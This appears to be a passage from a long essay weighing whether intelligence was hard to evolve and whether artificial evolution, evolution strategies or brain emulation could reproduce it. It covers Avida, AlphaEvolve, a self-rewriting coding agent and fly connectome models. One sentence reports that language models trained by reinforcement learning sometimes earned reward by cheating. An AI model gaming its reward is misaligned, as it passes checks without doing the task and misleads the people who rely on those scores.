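Some kinds of luck don't affect the timing of evolution. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a million can develop into a human brain, and whichever design comes first takes over. Almost every planet then gets stuck with animals that never become very clever, while on the few lucky planets intelligence evolves on an ordinary schedule. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the model can't detect a dead end like this. This is a serious gap, because finding a design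 that can develop much further may be the problem AI researchers face, though they have the advantage of being able to abandon a bad design and start again.

In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend the simple model to include catastrophes that can undo a step. A planet with frequent catastrophes is more likely to evolve intelligence if the steps come close together, before a catastrophe can undo them. There might then have been more hard steps than the simple model suggests. Shulman and Bostrom think this effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe, since longer periods also give a planet many more chances to make the steps.

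### Animals that became clever separately

Human intelligence had to evolve for us to be here, but our existence doesn't depend on octopuses having become intelligent too. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, is therefore evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve that isn't biased by this selection effect.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny, wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, and they can remember, use tools and communicate by sight. The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. The ancestors of elephants split from ours about 100 million years ago.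 Elephants use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors, and some researchers think they match the great apes in intelligence.

Tool use is found in several distant branches of the evolutionary tree, so getting there from a worm's nervous system probably isn't very hard, at least on a planet like Earth. If it had taken extraordinary luck, we would expect to find tool use only among our own ancestors and their close relatives.

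Research on brain development supports this conclusion for birds. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) traced where and when neurons form in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals process sensory information through similar circuits, but the neurons in these circuits form in different regions and at different times in the embryo, which suggests that the two groups evolved the circuits separately. Hecker and colleagues (2025) compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off in the brain cells of chickens and mammals. These were very similar in inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, and varied more in excitatory ones. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved some circuits separately, but partly from components inherited from a common ancestor.

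A trait could evolve in many lineages and still depend on luck in their common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the lineages inherited from a common ancestor. Counting how many times eyes evolved would overlook how much each lineage owed to that inheritance. Similarly, the intelligence of octopuses, crows and humans may depend on some lucky feature of an ancient worm from which they all descend. Nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, so evolving the first neurons might have been arbitrarily hard. This matters for AI only if artificial neurons lack whatever made biological neurons so useful.

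A shared environment could hide luck in the same way. Birds and mammals both spread after an asteroid wiped out the other dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If large, clever land animals could evolve only after such a disaster, crows and elephants aren't fully independent examples of intelligence evolving. Octopuses are probably better evidence on this point because they live in the sea.

Clever animals may also have a kind of intelligence that can't be scaled up to general intelligence. A chess program beats every human at chess, but making it bigger wouldn't make it generally intelligent. An octopus's brain could be limited in a similar way, and if so, we can learn little from its evolution about how hard it is to evolve ours. Octopuses and crows do seem more versatile than a chess program, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

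No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution can't show that the last stage was easy. This doesn't mean it was hard, because the first species to develop technology tends to take over the planet. Humans may have helped to drive out the Neanderthals, their closest competitors. Even if human-level intelligence evolved easily from apes or crows, the first species to reach it would probably be the only one.

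Shulman is left with three possibilities. Intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or our wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good design for a brain. The animal evidence doesn't let us choose among them.

### The argument that there were no hard steps

Mills and colleagues reject the reasoning that led Carter to propose hard steps. Their reassessment appeared in *Science Advances* on 14 February 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with nuclei, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*.

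Mills and colleagues acknowledge that these five fit Hanson's model quite well. The gaps between them average 840 million years, and the longest are only two or three times the shortest. Each also appears to have happened only once. Carter's supporters take this as a sign that each was improbable, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations.

An evolutionary event that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other cases leaving no surviving descendants. Plants owe their ability to photosynthesise to a bacterium that began living inside one of their ancestors more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria much later, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with over 500,000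 species of land plants. If those three had lived a billion years ago and died out, scientists today would probably not know that they had existed.

Another explanation is that the first success prevented a second. Early photosynthesising bacteria may have outcompeted any newcomers before the newcomers could perfect the chemistry. A successful group can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. For example, life began when the air had no oxygen and later added it to the air, so life probably couldn't begin in the same way today.

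This shows that an event could happen only once without having been improbable, but it doesn't show that any of the five was probable. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't disproved the hard-steps model, but they offer a rival explanation for our late arrival. Carter had thought such an explanation was hard to imagine.

Their explanation is that the Earth couldn't support humans until recently. The air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, roughly halfway through Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need some oxygen, and humans need much more. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, humans can't live long-term on less than about 53 to 59% of today's level, and fires need about 88% to burn in the open. Oxygen settled near its present level only 400 to 420 million years ago, so the Earth has been suitable for humans for about the last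 9% of its history.

If this is right, Carter measured from too early a starting point. Most of the delay was the time it took to oxygenate the air, and geological processes such as the cooling of the Earth's interior can easily take billions of years. We can also use the power rule to estimate how much luck was needed after that. Humans appeared about 0.4 billion years into a suitable period that will last about 1.5 billion years. Only 27% of successful planets would finish that early with one hard step after the air became suitable, and only 7% with two. The oxygen explanation therefore fits best with few or no hard steps in the later history of animals, the part most relevant to intelligence.

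The explanation is weaker for earlier events. Changes in oxygen can't explain when life or photosynthesis began, since both began before there was much oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that the oceans may have been too hot for photosynthesising bacteria, but scientists disagree about how hot they were. It is also unclear whether a planet with photosynthesis will usually end up with enough oxygen in time. If it usually won't, the hard step was geological instead of biological, as Mills and colleagues admit. Engineers wouldn't have to repeat that step, but intelligence would still be rare in the universe.

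Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, still think there were hard steps. They propose two, the genetic code and symbolic language, and point out that neither is among the five that Mills and colleagues examined. These two steps are close to Carter's original pair.

Prokopenko and colleagues think both steps were hard because a code is useless without something to read it. Cells translate genes into proteins using molecular machinery that is itself encoded in the genes. Neither would have been much use without the other, so they had to develop together. Likewise, a word for something absent is useless to a speaker unless listeners already understand it. They compare crossing such a threshold to balancing on a saddle. A ball released at the front of a saddle will roll to the middle if it starts exactly on the center line, but will fall off if it starts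 slightly to one side.

They describe this as a conjecture. Mutual dependence is a good reason to think a step was difficult, but not that it would take longer than the Earth remains habitable. A code and its reader might also improve together in small stages, starting from a crude version of each. If they are right about language, the implications for AI are still mild, because language models learn from text that people have already written, so their developers never had to evolve a language.

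### Findings that would change the odds

Other planets would provide the best evidence, because our existence doesn't depend on whether life evolved there. Mills and colleagues expect telescopes to help by detecting the gases around Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, few of these planets will have gases that only life produces. If life starts easily but photosynthesis or oxygenation is hard, many will show signs of life but few will have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on the older planets, and some should show signs of technology.

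Most of these results would concern steps that AI developers can skip. Even if half the Earth-like planets in the galaxy had oxygen and animals, there could still be a nearly impossible step between animals and people. Detecting a single alien civilisation nearby would be far more informative, since it would be strong evidence that the odds of intelligence evolving are nowhere near as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Failing to find one is less informative, because astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky.

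Biologists could also learn more from the clever animals on Earth. If octopuses solved unfamiliar problems by methods much like ours, using neural circuits that evolved separately, it would be harder to argue that their kind of intelligence could never have developed further. If their abilities were a collection of narrow tricks, or if every clever animal relied on the same rare feature inherited from a shared wormlike ancestor, the case that human intelligence was a lucky accident would be stronger.

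## How natural selection compares with engineered search

Intelligence may usually evolve on planets like ours, but natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first neurons to people. Whether engineers can get there faster depends partly on how much information a search gains from each trial. Biologists have worked out limits on how much information natural selection can gain per generation, and computer scientists have run artificial evolution long enough to compare it with other methods.

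### How much selection can add to a genome

Biologists measure what selection adds to a genome in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed. Selection has picked one child in eight, which takes three yes-or-no choices, so it can add at most three bits in that generation. Yudkowsky (2007) repeats this argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and believes it goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Real selection adds less, because many deaths have nothing to do with genes.

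Kimura (1961) showed in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* that the rate at which selection adds genetic information is proportional to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His standard load of 0.199, divided by the natural logarithm of 2, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that selection had added around 10⁸ bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began, which fits his rate if a generation lasts about a year.

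Robert Worden reached an even lower figure in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). He argued that selection on some part of an organism, such as its brain, typically adds only a small fraction of a bit per generation, even in species that reproduce sexually. If so, selection can have added very little to the design of the human brain since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The physicist David MacKay calculated in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* that a population gains at most about one bit of information per generation if mutation is its only source of variation, but around √G bits if its members also reproduce sexually, where G is the size of the genome in bits.

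Sex speeds up natural selection by keeping a population varied. Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each either right or wrong. In a large random population, the average individual has 5,000 sites right, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half breed, the parents average about 5,040. Without sex, the children are copies of their parents, so within a few generations the best families take over, everyone is nearly identical, and further progress depends on new mutations. With sex, each child gets a fresh mixture of two parents' genes, so the children vary almost as widely as before, and the next round of selection raises the average by another 30 sites or so. The sexual population can get nearly all its sites right in a few hundred generations, while the asexual one needs thousands.

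MacKay's model assumes that every site contributes equally and independently to fitness, which is rarely true of real genes. But his result shows that the low limits aren't a law of nature.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proved a more general limit, which doesn't require genes to act separately. The information added per generation can't exceed k × N × C, where N is the population size, C is the cost of selection (a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce), and k is 1 for asexual species or 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. Kimura's and Worden's limits were close to C alone, so the new limit is higher by a factor of about N.

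The factor of N comes from weak selection. Suppose one member of a population of 100 carries a useful gene. By luck alone, the gene would have a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone, so guaranteeing its spread adds log₂100, or 6.6 bits. A breeder could do this in one generation by letting only the carrier reproduce, but the cost of selection would also be 6.6, because all 100 births would repeat the same choice. Weak selection spreads the gene less reliably, but it can add up to 100 bits for each unit of cost. Kimura and Worden missed this because they left chance out of their models.

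Weak selection can have large effects when it acts on many sites together. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a trait depended on 1,000 sites, and each useful variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit of information at each site, which would be hard to notice, but 88 bits in the trait as a whole.

Human evolution illustrates the difference between the limits. At 25 years per generation, 240,000 generations have passed in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. At Kimura's rate, selection would have added 70,000 bits, which is about 9 kilobytes, or roughly 1,500 words. Hledík and colleagues consider a sexual population with an effective size of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, which gives a limit of 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over 240,000 generations, that limit allows 18 megabytes of the genome's 750,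 which is 2,000 times as much as Kimura's rate.

Hledík and colleagues calculate that at this rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They doubt that it did, because some selection was probably strong, and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. They call the cost of 0.03 "meager", but by their formula for weak selection, an individual's expected number of offspring would typically differ from the average by about a fifth.

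Yudkowsky had used the older, lower limit to argue that a genome can hold only a modest amount of meaningful information. He later added that a simple simulation with sexual reproduction had failed to match that limit. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a genome could hold was inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple it. Hledík and colleagues derive the same relationship for large populations with plenty of mutation, and credit Chris Watkins with finding it first.

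These results also apply to evolutionary algorithms. A team that keeps only the best of a thousand candidates gains at most about ten bits a round. It could gain more by keeping the better half and recombining them, provided that the candidates' good features still worked when mixed. This condition is hard for learning algorithms to meet, because half of one design joined to half of another usually doesn't run.

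### When genes depend on one another

Epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on others, occurs throughout living things. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes how much it can matter, using a standard model in which a population keeps every helpful mutation until no single change would improve it.

If the sites in a genome don't interact, the population always reaches the best possible genome. Starting from random DNA, about three quarters of the sites have to change. If every site affects every other, evolution stops after about ln(3L − 1) helpful mutations, where L is the number of sites. For a bacterium with 5 million sites, that is about 17 mutations, or one for every 300,000 sites. The population is then stuck on a local peak, a genome that any single change would make worse, and the rest of its sites are still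 random.

Biologists often estimate how much information a genome contains by counting the sites where selection removes mutations. In the human genome, these sites make up at least 7% of the letters, or 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. But selection would also remove mutations at every site in a bacterium stuck with a genome that any mutation would make worse, even if selection had chosen almost none of its letters. Peck and Waxman conclude that these counts are unreliable. Real genomes lie somewhere between this case and one where selection chose every letter it now preserves, and nobody knows exactly where.

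When genes interact moderately, a population may never reach a fitness peak. Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) treats the climb to a local peak as a computing problem. It shows that once each gene's effect depends on as few as two others, reaching even a local peak can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of genes, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true. Even in some simpler cases, with a single peak and a short path to it, natural selection can take an exponentially long route because it follows whichever step helps immediately.

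Kaznatcheev's result covers every method of search, so engineers can't escape the harder cases with a cleverer method, but they can choose a different problem. An engineer whose design is full of parts that interfere with each other can start again with a design that improves more smoothly. Large neural networks succeed partly because training them rarely gets badly stuck.

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what evolution could learn in a reasonable time. He treated an organism as a rule for responding to its surroundings. Selection depends only on how well slightly different rules do overall, not on which individual responses were right. Valiant called a kind of behaviour evolvable if a population could come close to the best rule from any starting point, with the population size and the number of generations growing no faster than a fixed power of the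 size of the problem.

Natural selection is inefficient at finding some simple rules. One example is a puzzle with 50 switches, some of them secretly connected to a lamp that lights when an odd number of the connected switches are on. A guess that is wrong about even one switch predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time over random settings, the same as a guess that is wrong about all of them. Selection therefore can't favor guesses that are closer to the truth, and would have to try up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. An engineer who recorded the result of each trial could solve the puzzle with algebra after about 60 trials.

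Gradient descent does no better than evolution on large versions of this puzzle because the slope is almost the same whichever switches are connected, as Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). So the engineer's advantage here comes from keeping and analysing individual results, not from the way most neural networks learn. There is no sign that intelligence resembles the switch puzzle, and if it did, evolution would have been very unlikely to find it.

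### What a gradient adds to a score

Gradient descent saves more computing as the number of parameters grows. Suppose an engineer wants to know how each parameter of a network affects its error, but can only run the network and measure the error. The obvious method is to change one parameter at a time and run the network again after each change. This takes one extra run per parameter, so a network with a billion parameters needs a billion extra runs. Backpropagation calculates the effects of all the parameters with about as much computing as three runs, whatever the size of the network.

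An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts numbers. To train a network, it randomly changes all the parameters in each of N copies, scores the copies, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. If the network has n parameters, a random change is almost at right angles to the best direction. Averaging N changes helps, but on a simple bowl-shaped problem, one step still achieves only about N/n as much as a step along the gradient. With 30 copies of a network with 3 billion parameters, a step achieves about one hundred-millionth as much.

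A real network's score surface is more complicated than a simple bowl. If only a few thousand directions in parameter space make much difference to the score, the search is roughly as hard as one with a few thousand parameters. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* to explain how they could adjust large language models without backpropagation.

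Many tasks don't have the smooth error that gradient descent needs. For example, a robot falls over or it doesn't, and an answer is right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can still train a network on such tasks. It calculates gradients inside the network, but all its information about success comes from a score, so it has less of an advantage over evolution.

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI compared an evolution strategy with reinforcement learning. Using 1,440 processor cores, the evolution strategy taught a simulated human figure to walk in 10 minutes. It was fast because altered copies of the network could run on separate machines that had to exchange little more than their scores. On Atari games it did about as well as a leading reinforcement learning method, but needed 3 to 10 times as much game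 experience.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found that the method also worked on language models with billions of parameters. The earlier networks had a few million at most, and researchers had mostly assumed that the method would fail on models this large. The team trained finished language models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950, because 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every parameter, and scored the copies' answers. They then added the noise back into the original, giving more weight to the noise from copies that had scored well. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 copies or more for much smaller networks.

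The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The column for reinforcement learning gives the best of the three versions they tried.

| Model | Parameters | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
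| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did better than reinforcement learning in every comparison using one fixed set of settings, although Qiu and colleagues adjusted the settings for reinforcement learning separately for each model. They also report that it needed fewer samples, gave more consistent results when repeated, and was less likely to earn reward by cheating. They attribute this last difference to the method rewarding a group of similar models together, so that a trick that works for only one of them earns little reward.

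The results are impressive, but they come from one puzzle, and reinforcement learning might have done better with a wider search of settings. They are also weak evidence about evolution from simple beginnings. The models had already learned language and arithmetic by gradient descent on human text, so 30 copies may well have been enough because the search only had to bring out an ability that was probably close to what the models could already do.

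Training a model from scratch this way is a harder test. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) found a way to apply random changes with much less computation, and used enormous populations to train a small language model from scratch without backpropagation. But the model was far less capable than those in the table, and gradient descent is known to work extremely well for predicting text.

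### Avida and the need for intermediate rewards

An evolution strategy adjusts numbers inside a network that people designed. In Avida, a system for studying evolution, the computer programs evolve. Each program copies itself, and the copying errors are the mutations. A program that performs useful calculations gets more processing time, so it makes more copies of itself.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to test whether random mutation could produce something complicated. They started each population with a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. They rewarded programs for performing nine logical operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of binary digits and marks the places where they match. The programs could build these operations only from a much simpler one, and the shortest EQU program the researchers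 knew of took 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It didn't evolve in any of another 50 populations where only EQU earned a reward. With 26 possible instructions, there are about 8 × 10²⁶ 19-instruction sequences, far too many to find a particular one by luck. In the first set of populations, rewards for simpler operations had preserved the parts from which EQU later evolved.

Different populations reached EQU by different routes, so no particular simpler operation was essential. Some of the mutations that led to it were harmful when they first appeared, so not every step had to help immediately. Both findings are encouraging for artificial evolution. But people chose the nine operations and gave larger rewards for harder ones. On Earth, the living world provided a similar series of rewards that led to general intelligence without anyone designing it, but nobody knows what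 series would do the same in artificial evolution.

### Mutations proposed by a language model

Changing one character of a program at random usually breaks it. In recent systems, a language model suggests the changes instead. The best known is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). It keeps a collection of programs and their scores, shows some of the better ones to a language model, and asks for an improvement. An automatic test scores each new program, and the good ones join the collection.

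AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. Its developers also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer in about three quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

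Turing thought an experimenter would beat natural selection by working out what kind of mutation would fix a fault. In AlphaEvolve, a language model does this, using what it learned from programs and papers that people wrote. The results were worse when the developers removed the evolutionary loop and asked the model to improve the same starting program repeatedly. This is good evidence that selection adds something to a knowledgeable source of ideas, but it doesn't show what selection could do with blind mutation.

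The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it edit files and run programs. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks it completed rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another coding test. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the agent improved by giving itself better tools and procedures, such as a more precise way of editing files.

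The system kept an archive of earlier agents, including mediocre ones, and could return to any of them. Several of the best agents descended from ones that had scored worse than their own parents, much as some harmful mutations in Avida later proved useful. A version that always built on the latest agent improved much less.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat all the earlier ones rather than pass a fixed test, so the task got harder as the programs improved. The programs gradually got better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more and more alike, much as separate lineages of animals have evolved similar solutions.

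That could mean the game has a few good general strategies, and any competent search will find them. But every run used the same language model to suggest changes, so the runs shared a source of ideas, just as animal lineages share genes. Repeating the experiment with random mutation, or with models trained on different text, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Why artificial evolution runs out of new things

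Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, whereas artificial evolution usually produces a burst of novelty and then stops. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray released a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer called Tierra. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved and copied themselves using their neighbours' code. Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and later other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. After that, the changes became smaller and nothing of comparable interest appeared.

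*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) compared the fossil record with artificial systems by tracking how many new features appear and persist. By this measure, adaptive novelty grew without any obvious limit in the fossil record but not in those artificial systems. Researchers call a process that keeps producing new and interesting things open-ended.

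A fixed goal is one reason evolution stops. Once programs in Avida perform all nine operations, they have little left to gain except speed. A goal can also lead the search into a dead end before it reaches the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze in which the direct route towards the exit led into a trap. Three of 40 runs solved the maze when they selected robots that finished closer to the exit, compared with 39 of 40 when they ignored the exit and selected robots that ended up somewhere new.

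Seeking novelty works in a maze because the number of places to go is limited. In a larger world, a search can keep finding new behaviors that are useless. Wang, Lehman and colleagues dealt with this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019) by evolving the problems along with the solutions. Their program generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and let walkers trained on one course try the others. Some walkers eventually mastered courses that the researchers couldn't solve by training directly on them. But the program could vary only a few features of the courses, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps, so it couldn't invent other kinds of problems.

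In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define an open-ended system as one whose products stay both novel and learnable for an observer. Products are novel if the observer can't predict later ones well from earlier ones, and learnable if seeing more of them improves the predictions. This rules out random noise, which never becomes learnable, and systems that have stalled, whose products soon stop being novel. The definition depends on the observer, so a system could be open-ended for a mouse but not for a person.

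On a hard enough landscape, a population can keep improving almost indefinitely without reaching a peak. This result of Kaznatcheev's suggests that the problem isn't a lack of room for improvement. The biologist Richard Lenski has grown twelve populations of bacteria in flasks since 1988. After 50,000 generations in a very simple environment, they were still becoming fitter, but they were also still bacteria. Steady improvement at one way of life doesn't lead to intelligence unless new ways of life keep appearing, and nobody has found a way to make that happen for long in a computer.

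Researchers have made more progress on how evolution begins. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a simulated soup with about 130,000 random programs of 64 bytes and repeatedly joined pairs, ran them and separated them. They set no goal and gave no reward, but in about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over, though they remained very simple. So self-copying isn't necessarily hard to reach in a computer, even if it was unlikely on the early Earth.

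### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

The failures so far could be due to insufficient scale, or the task could be impossible. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that it is impossible in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Their argument is about learning from data rather than about evolution, but if they were right, nearly every approach engineers now use would fail.

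"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" imagines an engineer with every advantage, including unlimited examples of how people behave in different situations and any possible learning method. The engineer has to produce a program that behaves as a person might, but only somewhat more often than chance. The paper proves that no method can guarantee this in a feasible amount of time, unless problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable turn out to be easy. As situations become more complicated, the resources needed grow faster than anyone could supply them. The paper concludes that AI systems made in the near future will be at best "decoys", which look like human minds without being like them.

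In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. It shows that no method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns constructed to hide the answer to a very hard puzzle, but it gives no reason to think human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. Guerzhoy thinks anyone trying to repair the proof would have to define "human-like" exactly and allow for each learning method's tendency to find some patterns more easily than others.

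I find no good answer to this objection in the theorem itself, because hardness in the general case often doesn't prevent success in practice. For example, gradient descent fails on Valiant's switch puzzle but trains networks to translate languages. Language models already respond as a person might in many situations, far more often than would happen by chance. If one denies that these responses are human-like in the relevant sense, the argument depends on the definition of "human-like" rather than the mathematics.

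Evolution also counts against any very broad claim of this kind, because a physical process with no foresight produced human minds in finite time and with finite resources. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, since natural selection didn't require matching samples of anyone's behaviour. That is correct, but it also means that the theorem is no obstacle to engineers who search for intelligence using a similar process.

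### An experiment that would settle the matter

Nobody has yet evolved anything close to general intelligence from simple beginnings. A convincing demonstration would start with simple self-copying programs or small random networks and mutate them blindly. The experimenters couldn't use a language model or human text anywhere, including in the design of the environment, or keep adjusting the rewards whenever progress stalled, because people would then deserve some of the credit for the result.

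The evolved systems would then have to learn tasks that played no part in their evolution. ARC-AGI-3 would be a reasonable early test, but a stronger one would be a rich physical world where the systems had to find food, make tools and learn from each other. The experimenters would also record all the computation they used, so that others could compare it with the estimates for evolution on Earth.

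A smaller version might be possible much sooner. A team could try to evolve a system that learns as flexibly as a honeybee, and measure how its ability grows as computation increases by several factors of ten. Steady growth would make the larger goal more plausible. If ability levelled off at the same point in several quite different artificial worlds, that would suggest that more computing power alone won't be enough.

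The team should also run the experiment many times to remove the observation selection effect. On Earth we can see only the history that led to us, but an experimenter also sees the failures. If 10 of 20 runs reached the honeybee's level, that stage couldn't have needed much luck, at least in that artificial world. If none did, a success rate above about 14% would be unlikely, because at that rate the chance of 20 straight failures is only about 5% (0.86²⁰). Failures would be harder to interpret than successes, because they might be due to the simulated world and not to evolution.

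## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to run a small brain

Copying a brain avoids having to search for a working design. Researchers already have connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, so they can test how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring.

### Why the worm still has no agreed emulation

Biologists published a nearly complete map of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986. An ordinary laptop can run a simple model of its 302 neurons, so computing power isn't the main obstacle. The map shows which neurons connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. Most of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, so a modeller has to get both the size and the timing of each response right.

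Some signals don't follow the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells the neuron has no synapse with. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites research that tracked how activity spreads through the worm and found that anatomy alone predicted it poorly.

OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. Its volunteers built a soft body with muscles that moves through simulated fluid, and software for modelling the neurons at several levels of detail. But a programmer can make the body crawl by sending a wave of contractions along it without using the model neurons, so crawling is poor evidence that those neurons work like the real ones.

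In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), Mengdi Zhao and colleagues connected a model of the worm's brain to a simulated body. They modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and adjusted the connections until pairs of neurons were active together about as often as in recordings from real worms. The simulated worm then zigzagged towards a target much as real worms do.

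This was progress, but recordings of an undisturbed animal often fit many different models, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. If two neurons always become active together, the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or a third may drive both. To find out which, researchers have to switch neurons on or off and see what changes. They can do this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, and some have proposed doing it systematically across the worm's entire nervous system. Even then, they would need to agree on what counts as success, because the field has no standard test.

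### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues tried the simplest plausible approach on a much bigger brain. They took 127,400 neurons from an early version of the female fly connectome and modeled them all as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the same properties. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts, fires if its voltage reaches −45, then returns to −52 and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Without input, its voltage drifts back to the resting level.

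Shiu and colleagues next decided whether each neuron excites or inhibits the cells it connects to. Software had already predicted each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. The team treated neurons predicted to release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and the rest as excitatory.

The strength of each connection in the model is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, a constant that is the same throughout the brain. The researchers adjusted only this constant, choosing it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make one feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. All the other values came from earlier research.

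With v for the voltage in millivolts, g for the input and time in milliseconds, the model follows two equations:

- dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20
- dg/dt = −g / 5

Each incoming spike adds 0.275 to g for every synapse it arrives through, or subtracts that amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The input fades quickly and the voltage responds slowly, so one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold, so to fire it needs excitatory spikes through about 160 synapses at nearly the same moment, whether they come from one neuron or many.

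The researchers then stimulated chosen neurons in the model and saw which others fired. When they activated the sugar sensors, the activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Activating the sensors on one side affected the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded robustly in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the wiring.

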